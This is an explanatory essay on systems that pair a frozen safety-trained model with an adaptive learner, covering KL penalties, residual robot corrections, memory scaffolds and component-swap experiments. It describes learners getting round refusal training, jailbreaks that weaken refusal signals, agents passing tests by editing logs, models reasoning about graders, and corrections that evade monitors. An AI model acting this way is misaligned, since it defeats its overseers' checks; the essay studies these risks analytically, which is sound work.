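# Frozen Priors and Adaptive Learners: Which Part of the System Carries the Values

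## What is a frozen prior with a learner on top?

Many AI systems combine a *frozen prior* with an *adaptive learner*. The frozen prior is a trained model that no longer changes and that supplies the system's default behaviour. The adaptive learner keeps changing in response to scores, feedback or the results of a search. Developers often put their rules of conduct into the frozen prior, for instance by training it to decline requests for help with a crime, and leave the learner to improve at some task. Sometimes the learner can score better by getting around the prior's trained behaviour. How easily it can do so depends largely on where it connects to the prior.

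For example, in *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5, a language model that Anthropic trained to refuse harmful requests, as a customer-service agent for a simulated bank. A second language model played the customers. The agent could search about 700 documents of bank policy and change records in a database, and it passed a task only if the database ended in the right state. After each conversation, the agent received a pass or fail verdict and, if it had failed, the correct sequence of actions. It then wrote a short rule (when this happens, do that) to an external store, which it could search in later conversations. The model's weights stayed fixed. Over four rounds of 97 tasks, the agent succeeded in 24.8% of attempts without the store and 39.7% with it.

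Mistral Large, a model with downloadable weights, gained more, at 2.6 times its baseline with corrections and 1.6 times with only the verdict. Each model also did better when it read the other's notes, so at least some of the new skill was in the notes. The authors work for The Memory Company, which makes the store, and their benchmark supplied error-free feedback that a real bank would not have. The scoring matters more here than the size of the gain. A refusal earns nothing unless it happens to leave the database in the right state.

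### The basic terms

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next piece of text. For a robot, the action is a motor command. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, describes the standard setup, in which an agent acts and its environment responds with a new observation and a *reward*, a single number that measures how good the step was. *Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for adjusting a policy by trial and error to increase the expected total reward.

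*Planning* means comparing possible courses of action before taking one, and it need not change the underlying model. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone whose planner revises the route about ten times a second, while a flight controller beneath it tracks that route about 200 times a second.

The *weights* of a neural network are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the network turns an input into an output. A model is frozen when its weights do not change. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) writes this condition as θₜ = θ₀, meaning that the weights at session *t* equal the weights at the start, however much experience the agent has logged elsewhere. A frozen network still gives different answers to different inputs, so a learner that controls the inputs has considerable power over the answers.

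In *safety training*, developers shape a model's conduct by showing it acceptable answers or rewarding answers that people prefer. This training gives the model *dispositions*, which are stable tendencies to act in certain ways in certain situations. The disposition researchers measure most is *refusal*, or declining harmful requests. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most earlier research looked only at chat and defined safety by whether the model complies with such requests.

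In statistics, a *prior* is the set of probabilities one assigns before seeing new evidence. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, applies the term to behaviour. There, the prior is a reference policy that can come from a language model, human knowledge or learned workflows, and the agent balances the reward it can earn against a penalty for deviating from that policy.

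### Measuring the departure

That cost requires a measure of how far one policy has moved from another. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*. For a learner's policy P and a frozen policy Q in a given situation, it is

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · ln [ P(a) / Q(a) ]

where the sum runs over every possible action *a*. With the natural logarithm the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. The value is zero when the two policies agree exactly and positive otherwise.

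Suppose a frozen model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and complies 10%, and a learner shifts the system to an even split. The divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), which comes to −0.294 + 0.805, or about 0.51 nats. If the learner makes the system comply every time, the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30 nats. The divergence depends on the order of the two policies, so exchanging P and Q gives 0.37 nats for the even split instead of 0.51.

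Two properties of the formula matter for safety. First, the divergence is infinite if the learner takes an action to which the frozen policy gives zero probability. *SkillShift-Bench* excludes that case by assuming that the reference gives every permitted action at least some minimum probability. With a minimum of one in a thousand, the divergence in a single choice cannot exceed ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. Second, when developers average the divergence over many situations, as they usually do in training, a large change in a rare situation has little effect on the average. If the harmful request in the example makes up one prompt in a thousand, a learner that always complies with it and copies the frozen model everywhere else has an average divergence of only 0.0023 nats.

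### Where the learner attaches

In robotics, the learner often adjusts the frozen policy's output. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, freeze robot policies that imitate demonstrations and train a small network to add a correction to each command, typically scaled down to a tenth. Researchers call the correction a *residual policy*.

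Chat models get much of their manner from a learner that is tied to a frozen prior through the objective, the quantity that training maximises. Developers freeze one copy of a model as a reference and train another copy to maximise its reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference, so a larger β penalises divergence more heavily. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the reference holds the model's fluency, its habit of following instructions and its starting probabilities over reasonable responses. The frozen copy is used only to calculate the penalty during training, so the deployed system can run without it.

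In search, the frozen model proposes answers and a search procedure chooses among them. *Reinforcement Learning* gives best-of-N sampling as a simple example. The frozen model writes N candidate answers, a reward function scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. The program can return only an answer that the frozen model proposed, but with a large N, the candidates will include answers that the model rarely gives.

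A learner can also be an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that developers train while the large model's original weights stay fixed. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to turn Qwen2.5 7B, an open language model with seven billion weights, into a detector of unsafe content. They also built small side networks that use the frozen model's internal activity to shift its answers towards safer ones. In that design, the frozen model provides general ability and the side networks provide safety, so knowing which part of a system is frozen isn't enough to tell where its values are.

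In most language-model agents, the learner is on the input side. A *scaffold* is the program around a language model that gives it tools, splits up tasks and passes on results. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes one commercial example, HubSpot's Breeze, in which a business customer fills in instruction templates and decides which actions need approval, while OpenAI's models run underneath. A scaffold starts to act as a learner when a person or the agent itself revises it based on results. Memory changes whenever something is added to it. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes the process as a loop in which the agent reads a relevant skill from its store, acts on it through the frozen model, and uses the feedback to write back an improved version. Researchers call agents that rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools from experience *self-evolving agents*.

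The frozen part can also come last and act as a *veto*. The learner chooses an action or an answer, and a fixed check then allows or blocks it. Krishna and colleagues note that developers usually deploy such guardrails as separate classifiers. One example is LlamaGuard, a language model fine-tuned to classify content as safe or unsafe.

| Where the learner attaches | What changes | What stays frozen | Real system |
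|---|---|---|---|
| Output (residual policy) | A small correction to each command | A robot policy that imitates demonstrations | DAWN, the method of Ma and colleagues |
| Objective (KL penalty) | A trainable copy of the model | The original, as a reference | Chat-model training from human feedback, as in *From Approximation to Emergence* |
| Choice of action (search) | Which candidate wins | The model that proposes candidates | Best-of-N sampling, as in *Reinforcement Learning* |
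| Weights (adapter) | A small set of added weights | Qwen2.5 7B | The unsafe-content detector of Krishna and colleagues |
| Input (scaffold) | Instructions, tools, approval rules | OpenAI's models | HubSpot Breeze, in Staufer and colleagues |
| Input (memory) | Stored notes | Claude Sonnet 5 | The banking agent of Tablan and colleagues |
| Reverse order (veto) | The model or agent that makes the choice | A classifier that can block it | LlamaGuard, in Krishna and colleagues |

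Working systems combine these arrangements. The banking agent has both a scaffold and a memory, and the memory service runs a safety filter that rejects malicious notes before they are stored.

### Why builders freeze one part

Most designers freeze the model mainly because of cost. *Memento-Skills* attributes the prevalence of frozen agents to the expense and complexity of continual weight updates. *AGM* (2026) kept a large robot policy frozen and trained only a verification head of 2.43 million weights, which checks whether a step has succeeded before the memory records it. On a task that required picking up an object a set number of times, the system succeeded in every trial, while the alternative required a fine-tuned vision-language model of four billion weights. In the same experiments, a version that logged progress after every attempt, successful or not, could do worse than one with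 no progress memory.

Freezing also protects what a model already does well. Training on new material can erase old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Ma and colleagues say they leave the base policy unchanged to avoid forgetting and instability. Tablan and colleagues add that every change to the weights requires a new round of evaluation and safety testing.

Many builders have to leave the model frozen because they can reach it only through an interface that its owner controls. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed the teams behind 20 agents in production or pilot use and found that 17 of the agents relied on closed models. Even where a provider offers fine-tuning, the teams had a reason to avoid it, because a new version of the base model can make the tuned one obsolete, and the team then has to pay for the training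 again.

The last reason is that a builder may expect safety training to carry over from a model that refuses harmful requests in conversation to the agent on top of it. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) calls this expectation a category error. It argues that a chatbot does harm through its text, whereas an agent does harm by using more authority than its user granted, and that the text the model sees does not specify that authority. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) makes the related point that an agent with tools can keep its language compliant while its actions cause harm. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* is more hopeful. Its experiments began from the hypothesis that later training for helpfulness would badly degrade an agent's safety, but its title indicates that safety training may persist.

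The hope matters because skipping a new round of safety tests makes sense only if results for the frozen model still describe the whole system. Gringras (2026) observes in *Safety Under Scaffolding* that safety benchmarks usually test bare models, while real deployments wrap them in scaffolds. Staufer and colleagues found safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 30 products in their index.

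### How common such systems are

At the end of 2025, nearly all of the index's 30 products ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Apart from the leading AI companies and Chinese developers, the firms behind these products build on models that someone else trained. Pan and colleagues found the same pattern in their interviews. Of their 20 cases, 14 used off-the-shelf models with no fine-tuning, five used supervised fine-tuning at least some of the time, and one used models trained by reinforcement learning. The exact shares deserve little weight because the sample is small and began with the researchers' professional contacts, and the interviews date from 2025.

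More recent work shows the learner's part of the system growing. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a pool of 683 papers, describes the weights of deployed language models as typically fixed while the memories, tools, skills and workflows around them change.

Some systems are exceptions because they update the acting model's weights, so the model is frozen only between updates. *ENGRAM* (2026) sorts agent-learning methods by whether these weights change, and its list includes SEAL, in which a model writes the material for its own weight updates, and AgentEvolver, which combines weight updates with reused experience. *ENGRAM*'s own method moves experience from an external memory into the weights. Before deleting a stored episode, it compares the updated model without the memory to the original model with it.

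## What would it mean for one part to carry the values?

The claim that an AI system's values are in its safety-trained model can mean three things. The model may *represent* harm, so that its internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests. It may have a *disposition* to act on that difference, for instance by refusing. Or it may have *control*, so that the whole system's conduct depends on it and would change if someone replaced it. Safety training aims at the disposition, but a bank that puts an agent in front of its customers needs to know whether the model controls what the agent does.

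### Representation, disposition and control

A language model's internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers. Researchers can often find a *direction*, a fixed pattern in those numbers, that goes with a concept. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Pushing the activity along the harmfulness direction made models treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing it along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without reversing the model's judgement of the request. Certain jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around safety training, worked by weakening the refusal signal while the model still represented the request as harmful. The harmfulness signal also largely survived fine-tuning that trained refusal away.

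Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, collected harmful answers from jailbroken Llama and Qwen models and estimated how much each weight contributed to them. They then set the strongest contributors to zero, except those that ordinary tasks also needed. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights sharply reduced harmful answers under jailbreaks and left most general abilities intact. The models could still recognise a harmful request and explain its risks. When the researchers also removed refusal, the models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text. Recognising harm, declining to help and being able to help therefore depend on partly different weights. But a model that keeps only the weights they deleted doesn't work at all, so even within one network it is hard to say that a behaviour is located in one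 place.

The gap also shows in what models write. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) tested models with downloadable weights and measured how often they correctly identified a harm and then gave guidance on it anyway. The rate was 4% for human trafficking and 79% for surveillance. If the models had a general disposition to avoid whatever they recognise as harmful, the rates would not vary this much. They seem instead to have many narrower dispositions, each tied to a kind of request.

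Reasoning about values also fails to close the gap between the values models state and the dialogue they then write. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared the two across 4,941 scenarios and found consistent mismatches, even when the models reasoned explicitly first. Auditing and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more reliably than intervening in the reasoning.

One part of a system can also have the disposition while another has control. A frozen model may refuse 99 times in 100 when tested alone, while a search procedure on top of it keeps selecting the one answer that isn't a refusal. A part can also exert control without any representation of harm, as the check on the database's final state did in the simulated bank described earlier. Its results shaped the rules that the agent wrote for itself.

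### The component swap

A *component swap* tests which part has control. The experimenter replaces one part, holds the other fixed and observes which part the behaviour follows. The smallest complete design combines two versions of each part, giving four systems. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) proposes this design for agent benchmarks, with two models and two harnesses (a harness is roughly the same as a scaffold). The tasks, their order, the scoring script and the stopping rules stay the same. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) make a related comparison between agents that rewrite their own instructions and paired copies that do not.

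In a system with a frozen prior and a learner, an experimenter can replace the prior and change the reward that drives the learner. The figures below are invented and show the share of test situations in which the trained system takes a harmful action. The neutral reward is the same for harmful and harmless actions, while the harmful reward is higher for harmful ones.

| | Neutral reward | Harmful reward | Effect of the reward |
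|---|---|---|---|
| Safe frozen part | 2% | 60% | 58 points |
| Unsafe frozen part | 20% | 70% | 50 points |
| Effect of the frozen part | 18 points | 10 points | |

In this example, harmful conduct depends mostly on the reward, which has an average effect of (58 + 50) / 2 = 54 points, compared with (18 + 10) / 2 = 14 points for the frozen part. The *interaction*, which measures how much the effect of one part depends on the other, is 58 − 50 = 8 points.

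Comparing the same figures as ratios gives a different impression. The unsafe part produces ten times as many harmful actions as the safe part under the neutral reward, but only about 1.2 times as many under the harmful reward. By that measure, the safe part gives almost no protection under the harmful reward.

A third summary divides up the variance, which is the average squared distance of the four figures from their mean of 38%. The reward accounts for 93% of the variance, the frozen part for 6% and the interaction for under 1%. Squaring the distances increases the larger effect's share. *MedicalHarness* (2026) compares models and harnesses on medical tasks, and its formulas extend this calculation to any number of each. Its "harness share" includes the interaction, although the interaction depends equally on the model.

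In real systems, the interaction between model and harness can be large enough to reverse a safety ranking. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and harness and found that changing the harness could more than quadruple the rate of successful attacks on the same model. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in the Nanobot harness, while MiniMax M3 was the safest in OpenClaw and Hermes. A safety score for the model alone could therefore mislead a builder choosing between the two.

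### Why the answer shifts with training

The result of a swap also depends on how long the learner trains. In this second invented table, the two frozen parts stay at 2% and 20% under the neutral reward however long training lasts, and only the harmful-reward column changes. The third row repeats the figures above.

| Training under the harmful reward | Safe part | Unsafe part | Average effect of the reward | Average effect of the frozen part |
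|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 20% | 0 points | 18 points |
| Short | 6% | 30% | 7 points | 21 points |
| Long | 60% | 70% | 54 points | 14 points |
| Until no more reward is available | 100% | 100% | 89 points | 9 points |

Even with correct measurements, a laboratory that stopped after the short run would conclude that the frozen part carries the values, and one that continued would conclude the opposite. The 9 points in the last row come entirely from the neutral reward, because the two systems now behave identically under the harmful reward.

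Geneticists faced this problem when they tried to divide human traits between genes and environment. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin 2006, reprinted from 1974) illustrates it with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to compare the volumes of mortar and brick. Lewontin argues that where causes interact, an analysis of variance describes only the particular mix of genes and environments in the sample. Even if a trait is fully heritable in one population, a simple change in the environment can still alter it completely. By the same reasoning, a refusal that has followed the frozen part in every swap so far could disappear under an untested reward.

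Lewontin also warns that holding one cause fixed can increase the total variation. In the first table, for example, the variance is 782 squared points across all four systems but 841 among those with the safe frozen part. A builder who standardises on the safe frozen part lowers the average rate of harm but makes conduct depend more on the reward.

The whole relation between the frozen part, the reward, the amount of training and the behaviour does generalise, but a single percentage for each part cannot express it.

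### What a complete optimiser leaves to the frozen part

The last row of the second table illustrates a general result. Write *f* for the frozen prior and *w* for everything the learner can change, such as adapter weights, stored notes or the choice among candidate answers. Together they produce a policy. The *reachable set* R(f) contains every policy that the system can follow as *w* varies and *f* stays fixed. Let J(π) be the expected reward of a policy π, and let C_f(π) be the cost of departing from the frozen prior. The learner's problem is then:

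maximise J(π) − C_f(π) over all π in R(f)

Now make three assumptions.

- Every policy is reachable, so R(f) is the set of all policies whichever prior the builder chose.
- Departures cost nothing, so C_f(π) = 0.
- Optimisation is complete, so the learner ends at a policy with the highest possible reward.

The learner now maximises J(π) over all policies, and *f* no longer appears in the problem. Let M be the set of policies that reach the maximum. Replacing *f* with another frozen prior leaves M unchanged, so both systems end with a policy in M. These policies all earn the same reward, so the frozen prior can affect only which of them the system ends with, and it has no effect if M has one member.

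Such ties may be common, because a reward usually measures only a few features of behavior. Policies also tie when they differ only in situations that training never includes, so a disposition that affects behavior only in those situations can persist because training never selects against it.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied how learning chooses among equally good solutions. In one experiment, they rewarded a small network for labelling an image of an even digit with any even digit, and likewise for odd digits, so each image had five equally good answers. They also studied policy-gradient training, which makes rewarded actions more probable. They proved that, with rewards of 0 or 1 and under certain regularity conditions, it ends at the fully successful policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. In their work, training changes the original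 model's own weights, so the original model has influence only as a starting point.

In an invented example, a starting model completes a task harmlessly 36% of the time, completes it through a harmful shortcut 4% of the time and fails the other 60%. Completing the task by either method earns a reward of 1. The fully successful policy nearest to the starting model keeps the nine-to-one ratio of harmless to harmful completions, so it is harmless 90% of the time and harmful 10%. Its divergence from the starting model is ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats. A policy that always takes the shortcut earns the same reward at a divergence of 3.22 nats. The nearest policy therefore preserves the starting model's preference for the harmless method, but the rate of harm still rises from 4% to 10%, even though both methods earn the same reward. If the shortcut earned even slightly more, a policy that fully maximised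 reward would take it every time.

### Exclusion, cost and the order of discovery

Each assumption in the proof can fail, and each failure gives the frozen prior a way to influence the result.

The frozen prior *excludes* a policy if the learner cannot reach it, however large the reward. A tight limit on a robot's corrections does this, and so does a veto that the learner cannot evade. Language models exclude very little in this strict sense, because they give some probability to almost any text. Excluding an action may also fail to exclude its result. For example, an agent that is blocked from deleting a file may still be able to overwrite it with blanks.

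If departures have a *cost*, a harmful policy h beats a safe policy s only when its extra reward exceeds its extra cost:

J(h) − J(s) > C_f(h) − C_f(s)

The frozen model in the earlier example refuses a harmful request 90% of the time. Suppose the reward is 1 for complying and 0.7 for refusing. Copying the frozen model then gives an average reward of 0.73, and always complying gives 1, a gain of 0.27. Always complying diverges from the frozen model by 2.30 nats. If the penalty is 0.1 per nat, the total penalty is 0.23, which is less than the gain, so always complying is better than copying. At 0.2 per nat the penalty is 0.46, which exceeds the gain, although a smaller shift towards compliance would still be better than copying.

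This route depends on the frozen prior giving low probability to the conduct its builders fear. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show why that may fail when the prior imitates a trusted person. In an unfamiliar situation, an ideal Bayesian imitator lacks evidence about what the person would do, so it has to leave some probability on acts the person would never choose. The learner can then choose those acts while diverging little from the imitator. The researchers prove that after a new and easily described kind of event, some policy with nearly maximal reward has only a small divergence from the imitator. The bound on this divergence doesn't depend on how much the imitator has learned from the person. More training data helps only by making such events rarer, which happens extremely slowly. The theorem concerns an idealised predictor, but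 any imitator with gaps in its data faces some version of this problem.

If optimisation is incomplete, the frozen prior affects which strategies the learner finds first and which it never finds. Suppose a frozen model produces a harmful trick once in 10,000 attempts. A learner that makes 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing the trick at least once. With 100,000 attempts, the chance is above 99.99%. The trick's rarity therefore offers much less protection as the number of attempts grows.

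Learning can also stall after a good start. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure a model by how many attempts it needs, on average, to produce a best answer. They built a problem where the starting model needs at most six attempts. Training with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, made the best answer extremely rare even as the average reward kept rising. The number of steps the algorithm then needed grows exponentially with how close to the optimum the result must be. A KL penalty towards the original model did not prevent the stall, but repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest policy did. The problem is artificial and has only one prompt, but it proves that rising reward does not mean a learner is near the optimum. Such a stall could keep a learner from reaching a harmful optimum or a good one.

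### Finding the agent

Instead of swapping a component, one can change the world around the system and see which part adapts. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently.

Their simplest example is a mouse on a row of three icy squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it 70% of the time and going left 30%. If the experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn of the change, the mouse starts going left. If a thermostat's heater is changed so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps working as before. It is therefore not an agent, although its designers would have built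 it differently if they had known about the change.

Kenton and colleagues group the training process with the mouse and, in general, a trained and frozen policy with the thermostat. When a learner is added on top of a frozen prior, their definition usually identifies the learner as the part that adapts. A frozen language model is a less clear case because it can respond to a change described in its prompt.

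Their actor-critic example shows the risk of looking at one part alone. A critic predicts the reward of each action, and an actor takes the action that the critic rates highest. With the critic held fixed, the actor does not respond to changes in how actions affect the world. The critic does respond, but it aims only to predict accurately. A diagram that shows the critic as the only agent therefore leads to the false conclusion that the system has no incentive to influence the world, when the pair together steers the world towards reward. A frozen model and a learner could likewise form a goal-directed system even if neither looks goal-directed when tested separately.

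The theorem behind their method assumes that agents optimise fully and that an agent with several equally good policies always picks the one that comes first in a fixed order. In the systems considered here, the frozen prior can supply that order.

### Learners that stop short

Real learners do not optimise fully, which supports a case for the frozen prior. *Two notions of a goal* recounts the AI safety researcher Alex Turner's argument that reward is not the optimisation target. On his view, reward strengthens whatever processes led to it, and a trained system need not pursue reward itself.

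Suppose an agent could pass its tests either by serving customers or by editing the test log. If the frozen model starts by serving customers, each success strengthens the habits that serve customers, and the agent may never try editing the log. In that case the learner, unlike a complete optimiser, never compares the two methods to find which brings more reward. Training selects for reward, but it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, which here includes serving customers well. The frozen prior therefore shapes what the learner comes to pursue, even when another method would bring more reward.

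I'd expect this protection to weaken in two circumstances.

One is continual learning. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes between learning from feedback and choosing actions. An agent whose training has ended only chooses actions, while a continual learner does both at once. An agent that keeps learning in deployment has new chances to find the log by accident, and one success may be enough to start strengthening the habit.

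A frozen model may already contain ideas about rewards and graders. A language model has read a great deal about how people train AI systems, so it may try to satisfy the grader from the start of training, which can then strengthen that tendency. According to OpenAI, training checkpoints of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without special prompting. Such written reasoning is a poor measure of the tendency, because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

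Ordinary test scores do not show whether a model is pursuing the grader's approval or the intended goal. As Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out, both aims produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The method it describes fine-tunes a model on synthetic documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that the two aims conflict. If the model's behaviour then follows the new belief, the model was pursuing the grader's approval.

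## How far can a learned correction move a frozen controller?

Robotics offers the simplest case of a learner on top of a frozen prior, because a robot's actions are numbers and one can calculate how far a correction moves them. In *residual policy learning*, the robot carries out the sum of the frozen command and the learned correction:

a = a_frozen + λ · c

Here *c* is the learned correction, which lies between −1 and 1 in the examples below. Its fixed scale, λ (lambda), is typically 0.1, as in the work of Ma and colleagues.

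At each step, the correction network receives the robot's situation and, in many versions, the frozen controller's command. After the robot acts, training uses the reward to improve a critic, which predicts the value of the summed command (the controller's command plus the correction). Training then adjusts the correction network towards sums with higher predicted value, without changing the frozen controller.

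### Where the method came from

Two groups published the idea in December 2018. In *Residual Policy Learning*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018) added a network's output to an existing controller's, without any λ. They initialized the network's last layer to zero, so the system initially behaved exactly like the controller. In one simulated task, a robot had to drag a block towards itself with a hook. The hand-written controller almost always succeeded until the researchers added noise to the robot's position readings, which cut its success rate to about 15%. A learned correction raised the rate to about 80%, while a network that learned from scratch made no progress.

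Silver and colleagues also point out that the learner can treat the frozen controller as part of the environment. The learner's output is added to the controller's, and the environment responds to the sum. If nothing limits the correction, the learner can cancel the frozen command by outputting the command it needs minus the frozen one. The reachable set then contains every policy that the correction network can express, and the frozen controller matters only as a starting point.

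In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) gave a real robot arm the task of sliding a block between two standing blocks without knocking them over. When the standing blocks were tilted, the hand-written controller succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts, and the version with a learned correction succeeded in 15 of 20. In another experiment they added a constant error to the commands, which they note the learner can simply counteract. The same training would also cancel a safeguard that reduced the reward.

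The paper shows mathematically that a well-designed feedback controller reliably returns the robot to its planned path after a disturbance, but only when the learned part is left out. That guarantee doesn't automatically follow once the learner is added.

Later work replaced the hand-written controllers with policies that imitate human demonstrations. *Res-HIL* (2026) describes the history of this work and credits the Policy Decorator method with introducing bounded corrections for large imitation policies.

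### The reach of a bounded correction

Suppose the frozen command is always 0.2 and λ is 0.1. In any one step, the executed command lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so the learner can speed the robot up or slow it down but cannot reverse it.

Now suppose each command is a movement and the robot's position is the sum of its movements. The frozen controller alone takes the robot to 20 after 100 steps. A learner that always pushes the same way can bring it to any point between 10 and 30, so the offset from the frozen path can reach 10 units, or 100 times the limit on a single step.

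A controller that follows a planned path behaves differently, because it reacts when the robot leaves the path. Let *e* be the offset and let the controller remove a fixed share *k* of it at each step. Engineers call this share the *gain*. If the learner pushes as hard as it can in one direction, the offset changes like this:

e_next = (1 − k) · e + λ

The offset e stops growing when the controller removes as much per step as the learner adds, which happens at e = λ/k. If the learner adds λ = 0.1 units per step and the controller's gain is k = 0.2, the offset stops growing at 0.5 units.

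| Steps | Offset with no reaction | Offset with gain 0.02 | Offset with gain 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 4.34 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 100.00 | 5.00 | 0.50 |

If the frozen part responds to drift, it limits how far the learner can drift however long the system runs, but otherwise it limits only how fast the learner drifts.

The controller's reaction has to be strong enough to keep up with the learner, though. If the controller in the last column could push back by at most 0.05 per step, the offset would be about 5.1 units after 100 steps and still growing. The controller also has to measure whatever is drifting, since an arm that tracks only the position of its hand won't correct a change in its grip force.

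A firm limit on the offset doesn't limit its consequences. An offset of half a unit is harmless in an empty room, but if a glass stands 0.3 units from the path, the learner can knock it over.

Some recent designs build on the reacting kind of controller. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) keeps a frozen policy that stabilises the robot and uses a separate channel to learn corrections from the robot's tracking errors. A gate regulates how much of the correction reaches the motors. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) describes residual policies as adapting a walking robot "without altering the inherent style of the nominal policy", meaning the frozen one. With a small λ, this description is fair for any single step. Whether it is fair over a long walk depends on whether the frozen policy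 pulls the robot back.

### What small corrections have achieved

Small corrections can turn a policy that nearly always fails into one that nearly always succeeds. Gong, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Online Residual Refinement via Koopman-Guided Dynamics Modeling*, froze policies that had learned simulated furniture assembly from demonstrations, then trained corrections scaled down to a tenth of their size. Their method, KORR, predicts where the frozen policy's command would lead and bases the correction on that prediction. They tested each system 1,024 times, with the parts placed close to their usual positions.

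| Task | Frozen policy alone | With KORR's correction |
|---|---|---|
| One table leg | 48.0% | 98.7% |
| Round table | 5.8% | 96.8% |
| Lamp | 5.6% | 89.7% |

The frozen policy still supplies most of the command at each step, but on the lamp and the round table the correction determines whether the robot succeeds. The size of each part's contribution to the command is therefore a poor guide to which part controls the outcome.

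The learner's gains were also narrow. An ordinary correction, without KORR's prediction step, succeeded 98.1% of the time on the table-leg task, but only 16.4% when the researchers scattered the parts more widely than in training. With KORR's correction, success fell to 22.3% under the wider scatter. A test under one set of conditions is therefore weak evidence of how the combined system behaves under another, even though the frozen part is the same in both.

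In *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies*, Ankile, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested their ResFiT method on a physical wheeled humanoid with two five-fingered hands. They trained a policy on human demonstrations, froze it, and trained a network to correct every command. The only reward was a 1 when a person judged the attempt successful. To compare the frozen policy with the corrected one, the evaluator started both from the same position without knowing which was which.

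The frozen policy picked up a woolly ball and put it in a box in 14% of attempts. After 134 practice attempts, or about 15 minutes of robot movement, the corrected policy succeeded in 64%. On a harder task, passing a package from one hand to the other and into a box, success rose from 23% to 64% after 343 attempts.

Ankile and colleagues call the frozen policy an "implicit safety constraint". Policies they trained without one were faster but too aggressive for a real robot. Of the residual experiments on robot arms and hands, this comes closest to showing that a frozen part preserves good conduct, but the researchers report it as an observation, without giving a measurement of aggression. Their robot also had force limits and a check against colliding with itself, so the frozen policy was not its only protection.

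They also say that their method cannot discover fundamentally different strategies while remaining stable. If that holds in general, the protection depends on how close a harmful action is to an ordinary one. A robot that hands over packages could learn to shove them, which takes only a little more force at the right moment, but learning to throw them would require a different movement.

Part of this limit comes from training. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) reports that learning usually collapsed if the correction ever pushed the robot too far from the situations in the demonstrations. The method therefore scales the correction down and keeps training on the demonstrations, even though this might limit performance. Better training methods could remove this part of the limit.

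### Faster learners and better frozen policies

Researchers are already removing some of these obstacles. Ankile and colleagues compared ResFiT, a residual training method that reuses old experience, with an earlier method that does not. On one simulated task, ResFiT needed about 200,000 steps and the earlier method needed about 40 million.

Ma and colleagues traced the remaining delay to the critic. At the start, the critic has no information about which commands near the frozen one are good. The frozen command is also so much larger than the correction that the correction barely changes the critic's estimate.

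Their method, DAWN, has two remedies. It first records 20,000 steps of the frozen policy acting alone, so that the critic can learn from them. It also normalises the critic's internal activity, which made the critic about twice as sensitive to the correction. Across six simulated tasks, DAWN reached about the same final performance as earlier methods roughly five times faster. Without the recordings of the frozen policy, the version they studied failed entirely on the hardest task, inserting a peg sideways into a hole.

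In that task, the researchers compared commands with and without the correction partway through training. The two sets were almost indistinguishable, but the critic's average prediction of future reward differed by 0.27 between them. A monitor that checked only for unusual commands could easily miss such a correction.

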